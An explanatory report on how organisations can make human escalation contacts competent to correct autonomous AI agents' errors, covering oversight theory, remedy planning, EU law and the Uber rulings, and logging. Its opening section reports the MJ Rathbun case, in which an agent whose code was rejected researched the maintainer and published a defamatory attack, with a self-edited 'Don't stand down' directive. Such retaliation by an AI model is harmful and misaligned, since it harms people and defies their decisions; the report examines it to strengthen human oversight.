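# Making human escalation contacts for autonomous AI agents competent to correct errors

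## What an escalation contact is and what competence requires

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a code repository, an email account or a payment system, without a person approving each step. A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to finish, and can last minutes or days. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a person. The agent, a monitoring program, a customer or a member of staff can trigger it. Organisations that use such agents usually name an escalation contact to receive these cases, and expect that person to correct errors when a run goes wrong.

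An escalation contact may be a senior clerk who takes over from a chatbot in a call centre, or the engineer on call at a software company. When a private individual runs an agent at home, the contact is whoever set it up. This was the case in a February 2026 incident that began with a routine refusal of some code.

### The matplotlib case

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Their policy requires a human behind any new code who can show that they understand the change. When an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh recognised an AI agent and closed the request. The agent then researched his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh (2026) explained in *An AI Agent Published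 a Hit Piece on Me* that no central body could shut down the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Shambaugh had publicly asked the agent's owner to get in touch, and that it was unclear whether the owner was paying attention.

Shambaugh later worked out from the public activity record that the agent had been active for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack 8 hours in. That left 51 hours in which someone with access could have stopped the agent. The agent posted an apology during that time, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

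The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh printed the statement in a fourth post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces in full under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment to find out whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it did. The agent scheduled its own reminders to look for mentions, submit code and answer comments. It also kept a blog, so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

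By this account, the agent did escalate. When it reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had not read the attack before it appeared, and when the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The operator also did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had been added to the agent's personality file, which the agent could edit itself. In the statement, the operator did not explain why the agent was left running for six days after the attack. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, in The Decoder, quoted the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

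Nobody can check much of this, because the operator is anonymous and the only activity records are the public ones on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. In his fourth post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the operator did direct it, better records or training would not have helped, because the contact was the source of the harm. If the agent acted on its own, which is more likely, the operator was an escalation contact who received the case and handed it back.

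### Approval, supervision and contact afterwards

An organisation can involve a person at three points in an agent's work. Before an action, the agent can stop and wait for a person to approve it. During a run, a person can watch the agent and step in. After an action, a person can take up the case if something has gone wrong, even if nobody was watching. The run may still be going at that point, as MJ Rathbun's was.

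Other papers divide oversight slightly differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints "in the loop", monitoring "on the loop" and review in batches, which match the categories used here fairly closely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight, and counts confirmation prompts before high-impact actions as a real-time mechanism, so approval and supervision partly overlap. They are still different jobs for the person doing them, because an approver judges a proposal that has not yet had any effect, whereas a supervisor has to notice, unprompted, that something is going wrong.

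Contact afterwards is the main subject here because the other two arrangements cannot cover every action. The Singapore document assumes that humans cannot approve each step when agents carry out long chains of them, and it advises agent developers to relax approval only when an agent's performance data justify it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise notes that one person cannot review every decision made by a fleet of agents that works continuously. It proposes an escalation policy, a set of criteria for when an agent should pause and ask. Each pause delays work and takes someone's attention, but skipping one risks an error that nobody can undo. Software can reduce the delay, although someone must still decide on each paused action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a control layer that holds one action for approval while the agent continues with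 whatever does not depend on it.

Relying on a human contact after an agent has acted is open to a serious objection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch errors and testing before deployment cannot list every possible sequence of actions. A contact with a full record can examine much more than the output, which answers part of the objection. But an error that nobody notices never reaches the contact, and a contact cannot recall a published secret. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work on agents at all, and irreversible actions are the plainest example. Contact afterwards therefore suits errors that are noticed while the harm can still be reversed or remedied. Where errors may go unnoticed or cannot be undone, an organisation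 also needs approval or supervision.

Research on approvers and supervisors is still useful evidence about escalation contacts, since they too must understand work they did not do. Contacts differ mainly in their situation awareness, which human-factors researchers define as noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen next. A supervisor who has followed a run from the start can build this awareness gradually, if they keep paying attention. A contact starts without it and has to build it from records, perhaps while the error is still spreading.

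### Four conditions for a competent contact

To correct an error, a contact must understand both the work and the agent, and be able to see what happened. They also need authority, meaning the permission and technical access to stop, reverse or replace the agent's actions, and the time and motive to use it.

These conditions are close to an existing account of human oversight in general. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combined psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to ask when a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk. They reasoned that someone can reliably avert a risk only if an action exists that would avert it, they are able to carry it out, they know about both the risk and the action, and they want to act. Hence their four conditions:

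- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, the will to do the job properly.

Authority is what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Their term epistemic access covers both understanding and seeing, which are worth separating because an organisation supplies them differently. It can hire or train for understanding, but even a well-trained contact cannot see a record that does not exist. Motive corresponds to fitting intentions. Time has no single counterpart. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, while exhaustion and wandering attention undermine self-control. These problems belong together under time here because whoever draws up the rota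 has to deal with all of them at once.

They deliberately leave competence off their list because, in their usage, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which largely repeats the other conditions. They add that an overseer without competence is unlikely to be effective, if they can be at all. For an escalation contact, competence has to cover what the post allows as well as the person's skill, since a skilled engineer without access to the payment system is not competent to reverse a payment. It is also a matter of degree, and correcting drug orders requires more of it than correcting delivery addresses.

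On their definition, a person is morally responsible for mitigating a risk when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A contact who lacks any of the three is therefore not responsible for an uncorrected error, though organisations may hold them responsible anyway. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

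### How a contact fails when one condition is missing

An invented case helps distinguish the conditions. A wholesaler's agent pays supplier invoices overnight. One supplier sends an invoice with a wrong tax number, then sends a corrected version under a new invoice number. The agent pays €18,400 for the first invoice on Monday and the same amount for the second on Thursday. On Friday morning a monitoring program flags the second payment as unusual and passes it to the escalation contact.

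Suppose the contact is a software engineer who can open every record, has permission to recall the money and has enough time to investigate. The engineer finds two invoices with different numbers, each paid according to the rules, and closes the case as a false alarm. A bookkeeper would have recognised a reissued invoice. But a bookkeeper who knew nothing about the agent could also fail, by recalling the money without realising that the agent goes through all unpaid invoices every night and will pay this one a third time. Sterz and colleagues give a medical parallel to the engineer's lack of bookkeeping knowledge, noting that physicians with more expertise in a disease know better when a diagnostic system is wrong.

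The second kind is harder to hire for. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests for competent use of generative AI, proposes the provisional term "agentic operational competence" for the skill of delegating to an agent while keeping control of what it may do, the state of the work, recovery from failures, and the review of results and evidence. This includes keeping a known good version and deciding whether to let the agent continue, narrow its task, rewind it, restart it or escalate. The standardised tests in the review do not cover several of these decisions, so a good score on one is weak evidence that someone can take over a failed run.

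A contact who knows both invoices and the agent, and has the same permission and the same free morning, would still confirm the payment if they saw only the agent's summary of Thursday's run. The summary accurately lists the invoice as received, matched to an order, and paid, but it doesn't include Monday's payment, which belongs to a different run.

Showing escalation contacts more information would not always prevent mistakes, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is more likely when a system works well, since it is then rational to attend to other things, and that a long period without bad consequences can turn it into what psychologists call learned carelessness. This complicates the practice of relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable, because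 the record that justifies fewer checks also makes the people who remain less inclined to check.

Lack of authority is easier to spot from outside. A contact who finds the duplicate in ten minutes may learn that the bank will recall the payment only until noon, that only the finance director can approve a recall, and that the director is on a plane. A pause button that stops new runs but leaves payments already queued at the bank untouched is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to influence the system. Shambaugh was in a similar position, although he was never the agent's contact. By his own account he was unusually well prepared, because he had experimented with a coding agent on his own machine, knew how OpenClaw agents worked, and could spend hours that day on a reply. He could read everything the agent published and had good reason to want it stopped,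 but he could only close the request and publish his own version of events.

Failures of the last condition are hard to notice. The wholesaler's contact may have the knowledge, records and permission to correct an error, but also have to close the month's accounts by five o'clock. The monitoring program has sent forty flags that month, all harmless, so the contact gives this one only a few seconds. Even a diligent person can have motives that discourage correcting an error. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave a wrong output standing if they expect trouble justifying the change. They also describe a conflict of roles, in which a manager must both recruit the best candidates and correct unfairness in the system that ranks them.

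MJ Rathbun's operator is the real example, though an imperfect one, because they did not fully know how the agent's personality file had changed. They still knew enough to act, since they had set up the machine, could read the blog and could send the agent instructions, and the agent had told them about the reaction. Shambaugh explains the six days by saying that once the story had spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

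## Deciding what the contact must be able to put right

An organisation cannot judge whether a contact has enough authority until it knows which errors that person will have to correct. It can work this out before the agent starts by listing the agent's possible errors and naming, for each one, a remedy, a person who may apply it and a deadline. If nobody can name all three for some error, the organisation has found a gap before it affects a customer.

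### Errors and remedies for a refund agent

The agent's tools are the best place to start, because an agent does harm through what it can change. Paying a refund, refusing a claim or sending an email affects people, while reading an order does not. For each action that affects people, someone who knows the work asks whether the agent could do it to the wrong person, in the wrong amount, at the wrong time or more than once, or fail to do it at all. Chemical engineers examine plants similarly, asking what would happen if each pipe had more flow, less flow or none.

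Suppose an online retailer's agent handles 20,000 refund requests a week. The agent decides whether the returns policy covers a request, pays or refuses, and emails the customer. The retailer sends payments to the bank in a single batch at 6 p.m. The escalation contact is an experienced customer-service clerk who may pay or cancel up to €250 per case, and a finance manager on duty can approve more. Three actions and five questions give fifteen combinations. Some make no sense, such as an email in the wrong amount, and many of the rest share a remedy, so the retailer has five errors to plan for.

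| Error | Reversal | Compensation | Correction of the cause | Who may act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | Pay the shortfall, or cancel an overpayment before it leaves | Bank charges that the shortfall caused | Correct the price or discount data that the agent reads | Contact up to €250, finance manager above that | Overpayment: 6 p.m. the same day. Shortfall: one working day |
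| Wrong customer | Cancel the payment before it leaves, and pay the right customer in any case | Costs of the delay to the right customer | Correct the rule that matches payments to accounts | Contact up to €250, finance manager above that; privacy officer if personal data went to a stranger | 6 p.m. the same day |
| Wrongly refused refund | Reopen the claim and pay | Postage and other costs of the refusal | Correct the policy text or rule that the agent applied | Contact up to €250, finance manager above that | Two working days from the complaint |
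| Wrong email sent | None after delivery | Losses of anyone who relied on the email | Correct the template or the address lookup | Contact sends a correction; privacy officer deals with disclosed data | Correction: two hours. Report to the data protection authority, if the law requires one: 72 hours |
| Same error across many orders | Stop the agent's refunds, then correct all affected orders together | The same terms for every affected customer | Correct and test before restarting | Contact stops the agent; finance manager and an engineer approve the mass correction | Stop: 15 minutes. List of affected orders: one working day |

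The retailer chose some of these deadlines, but others come from outside. Before 6 p.m. the contact can cancel an overpayment with one click; after that, the retailer has to ask the customer to send the money back. The 72-hour deadline comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies to report a leak of personal data unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the leak, so a contact who doesn't recognise a misdirected email as a leak can use up most of that time.

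The retailer should also note how it will find out about each error. Customers usually complain when they receive too little or nothing, but they often stay quiet when they receive too much, so the overpayment row is useless unless a program compares each refund with the price the customer paid.

An error across many orders needs its own row because a limit per case doesn't fit it. Suppose a new discount code leads the agent to refund 600 customers €12 too little each. Each case is far below the contact's limit, but the total is €7,200. At six minutes a case, one person would need 60 hours to correct them all, and if the agent repeats the mistake more than ten times an hour, the contact can't keep up. The contact has to stop the agent's refunds first, and then someone has to correct the orders in bulk. The bulk correction is an automated change to 600 accounts and can also go wrong, so it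 is worth trying it on ten orders first and checking those by hand.

### Reversal, compensation and correction of the cause

Reversal restores the situation that existed before the error, compensation makes up for any remaining loss, and correction of the cause keeps the agent from repeating the error. Organisations easily mistake one for another. A clerk who pays a wrongly refused customer has closed the case, but the agent will refuse the next customer with the same claim. The wholesaler's bookkeeper made this mistake by recalling a duplicate payment without correcting the cause, so the agent would make the payment again the following night.

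Contacts can usually reverse an error and compensate for it, but most cannot correct its cause, and they should not do so alone. A change to the agent's instructions affects about 120 refund requests an hour, and a clerk who rewrites the returns policy to fix one case may cause errors in many others. The contact instead needs a named engineer who must respond by a set time, and the power to keep the affected action switched off until the engineer has corrected the cause.

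Even a successful reversal can leave a loss. A company can reopen the account of a driver it wrongly suspended, but the driver has still lost several weeks of fares. If the contact can only reopen the account, someone else has to decide about compensation, and that person needs to be listed in the table too.

The contact can still limit the consequences of an action that can't be undone. If the retailer's agent emails one customer's order history to another, the contact can ask the recipient to delete it, warn the customer whose data was sent, and pay for any loss. The privacy officer decides whether to report the disclosure.

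The retailer has better options before the agent acts. It can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them, as the 6 p.m. batch already does for payments. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would let the retailer cancel them, but every customer would wait ten minutes longer. A delay only helps if a person or a program checks the pending action before it goes through. Where no delay is long enough, the action needs approval in advance.

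### How much the contact may do alone

There are three common ways to allocate authority: the contact acts alone, acts alone up to a limit, or only forwards the case to someone who can act. Suppose the retailer's contact receives 40 cases a week, 34 of them worth less than €250, and a finance manager takes four hours on average to answer. If the contact acts alone, no case waits for the manager. With a limit of €250, six cases wait, for a total of 24 hours. If the contact only forwards cases, all 40 wait, for a total of 160 hours. The delay can also rule out some remedies. When an answer takes four hours, an overpayment that reaches the contact after 2 p.m. will usually have gone to the bank before anyone cancels it.

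The risk of misuse is a reason to limit what the contact can pay. A contact who can pay any sum can send money to a friend or make an honest mistake of any size, and a practised fraudster only has to convince that one person. A limit per case reduces the damage less than it appears to, because a dishonest contact can invent 20 cases of €250 in a day and take €5,000. The retailer needs a daily limit as well, and someone else should check a sample of the contact's payments.

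Forwarding gives the contact the least opportunity for misuse, but it moves the decision to someone who knows less about the case. A manager who receives 40 short summaries a week may start approving them without reading them. The contact can see the error and explain it to the customer but can't correct it. For most refund errors, the limit is the best compromise, as long as a deputy can answer when the manager is away.

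Stopping the agent should follow a different rule from paying money. Every contact should be able to stop it alone, at any hour, because the retailer can restart an agent in minutes but may never recover a payment. A needless stop delays about 120 requests an hour, but a contact who expects a reprimand for each false alarm will hesitate, and delay does the most harm when an error is spreading.

Some organisations require two people to agree. This makes theft harder, but it doesn't help with errors if both people see the same incomplete information. Uber had such a rule for closing drivers' accounts, and its case shows how European law judges a reviewer.

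### What the GDPR expects of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on either of these exceptions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Many other laws have copied this safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found it in 12 of 19 policies that address solely automated decisions.

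Article 22 does not apply if a person is genuinely involved before the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. Otherwise, a person must be available afterwards to anyone who asks, which is the job of an escalation contact. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, considers the conditions for meaningful review similar in both situations.

The standard for that review comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written jointly by Europe's data protection authorities. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Information Commissioner's Office counts anything new that the affected person provides as part of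 that data. In more detailed guidance published in July 2025, the Dutch authority asks reviewers to weigh relevant factors that the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

A reviewer who only confirms that the software applied its rules correctly would fail this test. So would the retailer's clerk, if they could see why the agent refused a claim but not the photograph of the broken lamp that the customer sent afterwards. Refusing a small refund may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The case for applying it would be much stronger if the agent marked a customer as a fraudster and closed the account.

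### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. In the others, six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers demanded data about themselves and an explanation of the automated decisions that affected their work.

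BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes how Uber said it had closed the four accounts. Software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information that might confirm or rule out fraud. Both had to agree, according to the law firm De Clercq's summary of the earlier Amsterdam District Court judgment. That court had accepted the arrangement as meaningful human intervention.

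The Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The messages telling them their accounts were closed did not say what they had done. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the organisation that brought the cases, quotes the judgment as also finding that Uber had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are". The staff worked in Kraków, while most of the drivers were in Britain.

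WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team ever spoke to drivers after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The three closures were therefore solely automated decisions, and Uber had broken Article 22.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. It did not establish that the driver had committed fraud or that the interviewer was competent.

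The two outcomes suggest that the number of reviewers mattered less than what they could learn. Two employees who read the same fraud signal may agree only because neither has heard from the driver, who may have an innocent explanation that no database contains. But the court found only that Uber had failed to prove a meaningful review. The staff in Kraków may have reviewed the files carefully and left no usable record. An organisation that has to defend its reviewers should therefore keep a note of what each reviewer examined, whom they spoke to and what they could have changed.

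The court also decided what the companies had to tell drivers. According to the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), Uber had to disclose the factors behind its decisions and how much weight they carried at an aggregated level. Ola's case concerned its fraud probability scores, earnings profiles of drivers and allocation of rides. The court required enough information for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision, or to challenge it. Both companies argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court held that they could withhold some details to protect their secrets, but that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate.

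Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to explanation to solely automated decisions. A driver whose case passed through a genuine human review may therefore have no claim to it under the same provision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Whether a decision was fully automated matters little in practice for a contact, because a contact who can't find out which factors led to it can't explain it to the driver or tell whether it was wrong.

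Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 following a complaint that began in France with more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the fine concerned temporary blocks for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in these cases, whereas the 2023 ruling concerned reviewers who had not demonstrably done enough. Uber said it would appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

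An Australian case under a different law resembles the Amsterdam one more closely. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the country's workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider. Human employees had taken part in the decision to deactivate the rider, but they focused on the rider's automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85%, and did not consider the rider's side of the story. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary".

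### The contact person in the Platform Work Directive

The EU has since passed a law, the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831, on EUR-Lex), that requires digital platforms to designate a kind of escalation contact for the people who work through them, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 11, workers can discuss with this person the facts, circumstances and reasons behind any decision that an automated system took or supported. The contact person must have the "competence, training and authority necessary to exercise that function".

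That function is to discuss and clarify, and the article does not require the contact person to be able to change anything. Article 10 gives the people who oversee the systems the power to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal and discipline for using it. A platform could appoint the same people to both jobs. If it separates the jobs, it may meet the wording of Article 11 with a contact who understands the error and explains it well but has to forward the case. Article 11 gives that contact no equivalent protection, though pressing a colleague to reverse a decision can also make someone unpopular.

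The directive sets stronger requirements for remedies than for the contact person's powers. If a decision to suspend an account, refuse payment or change an important part of the contract infringes a worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform to correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, to offer adequate compensation. In either case, the platform must take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, including changing the system or no longer using it if appropriate. These duties correspond to reversal, compensation and correction of the cause in the refund table, and the platform must correct the cause even when it has fully reversed the decision. A separate article gives workers a right to redress, which matters to a driver who gets the account back but not the lost income.

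Under Article 11, a platform may have to correct a decision before its reply to the worker is due. A worker who asks for a review must receive a written reply within two weeks of the request, but the platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of taking it. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 12 March. The reply is due by 26 March, but the correction was due by 15 March. A platform that plans its staffing around the reply will often correct decisions late. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, so the contact for these decisions deals with another person's mistakes as well as the system's.

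Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several were not close. In May 2026 Germany was still drafting its legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU in August as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated law firm guide, reported that Hungary had taken no steps. The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it. Where that law is missing, couriers can still rely on the GDPR.

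The directive does not cover the retailer's refund agent, because the retailer's customers are not platform workers. The directive's wording is still a useful model for a job description, if the retailer adds the power to correct the decision.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the user organisation to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

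Reversing an agent's output is harder once the agent has acted on it. A recruiter can ignore a recommendation that nobody has acted on, but once an agent has rejected an applicant and told them so, the overseer needs access to the recruitment system as well as the agent's stop button.

These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and the management of workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the retailer may never have these duties, but a platform that uses software to suspend drivers probably will.

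Complying with the AI Act would not settle whether such a platform also complies with the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet both articles and still take a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It relies partly on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. On this view, a platform could appoint a trained overseer with a working stop button and still break Article 22 if that person let the software's suspensions through without examining the drivers' cases.

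## Keeping a record from which an error can be reconstructed

An escalation contact usually gets involved after the run, so they can only work with what was stored during it. The log is the time-stamped record of what the agent received, which tools it called, what those tools returned and what permissions the agent had. A trace is the on-screen account of the run, drawn from the log and often from the agent's own summaries. An organisation can redesign a poor trace later, but it can't recover a log entry that was never stored.

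### What the log must contain

The retailer's refund agent needs seven kinds of entry. Leaving out any one of them makes some error impossible to diagnose.

| Stored item | An error the contact cannot diagnose without it |
|---|---|
| Instruction, including the customer's message | The agent refunds a whole order although the customer returned one mug out of four. Either the request named the whole order or the agent misread it. |
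| Model version and prompt version | Wrong refusals begin on a Tuesday. The provider may have updated the model, or an engineer may have reworded the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. |
| Permissions at the time | The agent changes a customer's bank details, which it should not be able to do. Someone may have widened its access for a test, or it may have used an employee's login. |
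| Documents as they stood at the time | At 10 a.m. the agent refuses a return under a 14-day limit. At noon a colleague corrects the policy to 30 days, and the agent now seems to have misread it. |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | The agent refunds €8 instead of €80. The order system may have returned the wrong price, or the agent may have dropped a zero. |
| Changes to outside systems | The agent pays twice because the payment system carried out a request that seemed to have failed. |
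| Earlier human decisions | The agent refuses a late return that a colleague had accepted by phone. Judged by the policy alone, the refusal looks correct. |

In most of these cases the customer needs the same remedy whatever caused the error. The customer who received €8, for example, is owed another €72. The missing entry matters for correcting the cause, because repairing the price data will not help if the agent is dropping zeros.

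Software outside the agent should write the log and keep it where the agent can't change it. MJ Rathbun's operator could have found out when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the agent's personality file if a copy of the file had been saved elsewhere at every change. For documents such as the returns policy, a version number is enough as long as the old versions remain available. For the model, the log should include the dated version as well as the product name, since a provider can switch the same name to a newer version.

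Every entry should also include the order number, so that the contact can find other runs that dealt with the same order. The wholesaler's duplicate payment could not be seen in the record of either run alone.

### A wrong refund reconstructed from its log

Suppose a program that compares refunds with prices raises an alarm about order 71904 on 1 December. The contact opens this log:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
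|---|---|---|
| 09:58:02 | Agent software | Run 5127 starts. Instruction: decide the refund request for order 71904 and email the customer. Model version of 18 November, prompt version 31. Permissions: read orders, pay up to €150 per payment, send email |
| 09:58:04 | Agent software | Order lookup. Result: one coffee grinder, €80 paid, delivered 20 November |
| 09:58:05 | Agent software | Lookup of staff notes. Result: no earlier decisions or promises on this order |
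| 09:58:06 | Agent software | Returns policy opened, version 14: full refund within 30 days |
| 09:58:09 | Agent software | Payment request: €80, order 71904 |
| 09:58:10 | Payment system | Payment 3301, €80, order 71904, waiting for the 6 p.m. batch |
| 09:58:39 | Agent software | No answer to the payment request after 30 seconds |
| 09:58:40 | Model provider | Reasoning summary: the payment failed, so try it again |
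| 09:58:41 | Agent software | Payment request: €80, order 71904. Result: accepted as payment 3302 |
| 09:58:41 | Payment system | Payment 3302, €80, order 71904, waiting for the 6 p.m. batch |
| 09:58:44 | Agent software | Email to customer confirming a refund of €80. Result: delivered |
| 09:58:45 | Agent | Final report: refunded €80 and notified the customer |
| 11:20:00 | Checking program | Refunds of €160 exceed the price of €80. Case sent to the contact |

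The contact first works out the correct refund. The customer paid €80 and returned the grinder in time, so the policy entitles them to the full €80. The payment system recorded two payments of that amount. The second matches the agent's second request, which the system accepted. The first appeared one second after the agent's first request, which never got a reply. The payment system had therefore carried out the first request, but its reply was lost.

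Before cancelling anything, the contact checks whether someone meant the customer to have the extra €80. The staff notes contain no promise of compensation, so the contact cancels payment 3302, well before the 6 p.m. deadline and within their €250 limit. The contact tells the engineer that the error happened because the agent repeats a payment request without checking whether the first one went through. A common fix is to give each refund its own number and have the payment system reject a second request with the same number. The engineer should also search the log for other unanswered payment requests, because any of them may have caused a double payment.

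If the two entries from the payment system were missing, the log would show one failed payment and one successful one, and the contact would probably dismiss the alarm. If the log lacked only the line about the missing answer, the contact would still find the double payment, but the agent would appear to have paid twice for no reason, and the engineer might spend the afternoon rewording the prompt.

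### How much fuller records help

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to locate a failure when parts of the record are missing. They ran three agent systems on research and programming tasks, and 220 of the 380 runs failed. Software placed between the agents and the models copied every request, response and tool call. The resulting collection, TraceElephant, contains the instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and everything each component received and produced at each step.

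Experts then marked two things for each failure: which component was responsible, such as the planner or the web browser, and at which step the failure became inevitable. If a later component had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, the experts marked that later step. Language models tried to find the same component and step from more or less complete records. These are the results for the most accurate method that only read the records:

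| Record available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the instruction, configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without what each component received | 56% | 19% |
| Only what each component produced | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement in finding the right step, from 17% to 30%. A contact who has to correct a cause needs to know the step more than the component, and an incomplete record hides the step. In one of the three systems, the models found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. Early mistakes, such as a bad division of the task, often had no visible effect until much later.

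Models rather than people did the searching in this experiment, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models have overtaken these, so 30% may be too low for a current system. The loss from missing inputs should be more lasting, since no reader can recover information that isn't in the record. Chen and colleagues also examined an older collection of 184 failures that contains only the agents' outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of them. The task is difficult even with full records. When the experts first marked the decisive steps independently, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

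Rerunning the failed case helped a little more. When a model could return to a suspected step, change something and see what followed, it found the right step in 33% of cases. Replaying a run requires the same stored inputs as reading it, plus a copy of the system in which payments and emails have no real effect.

The older collection included some of the agents' intermediate reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not make up for the missing inputs, because a component's stated reasoning does not establish what information it had when it acted.

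### What the agent did, reasoned and reported

In the coffee grinder case, the agent requested two payments. It received no answer to the first request and reasonably but wrongly concluded that the payment had failed. It then reported a refund of €80, which was the amount of each payment rather than the total. The model wrote the reasoning and the report, while other software recorded the payment requests. When these accounts conflict, the contact should rely on the tool calls, and on the outside system's record where there is one.

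*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compares coding agents' accounts with their actions. It covers 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used the agents on their own projects. The study sorts what the agents planned, did and reported into six types of action, such as reading files, writing files and running commands.

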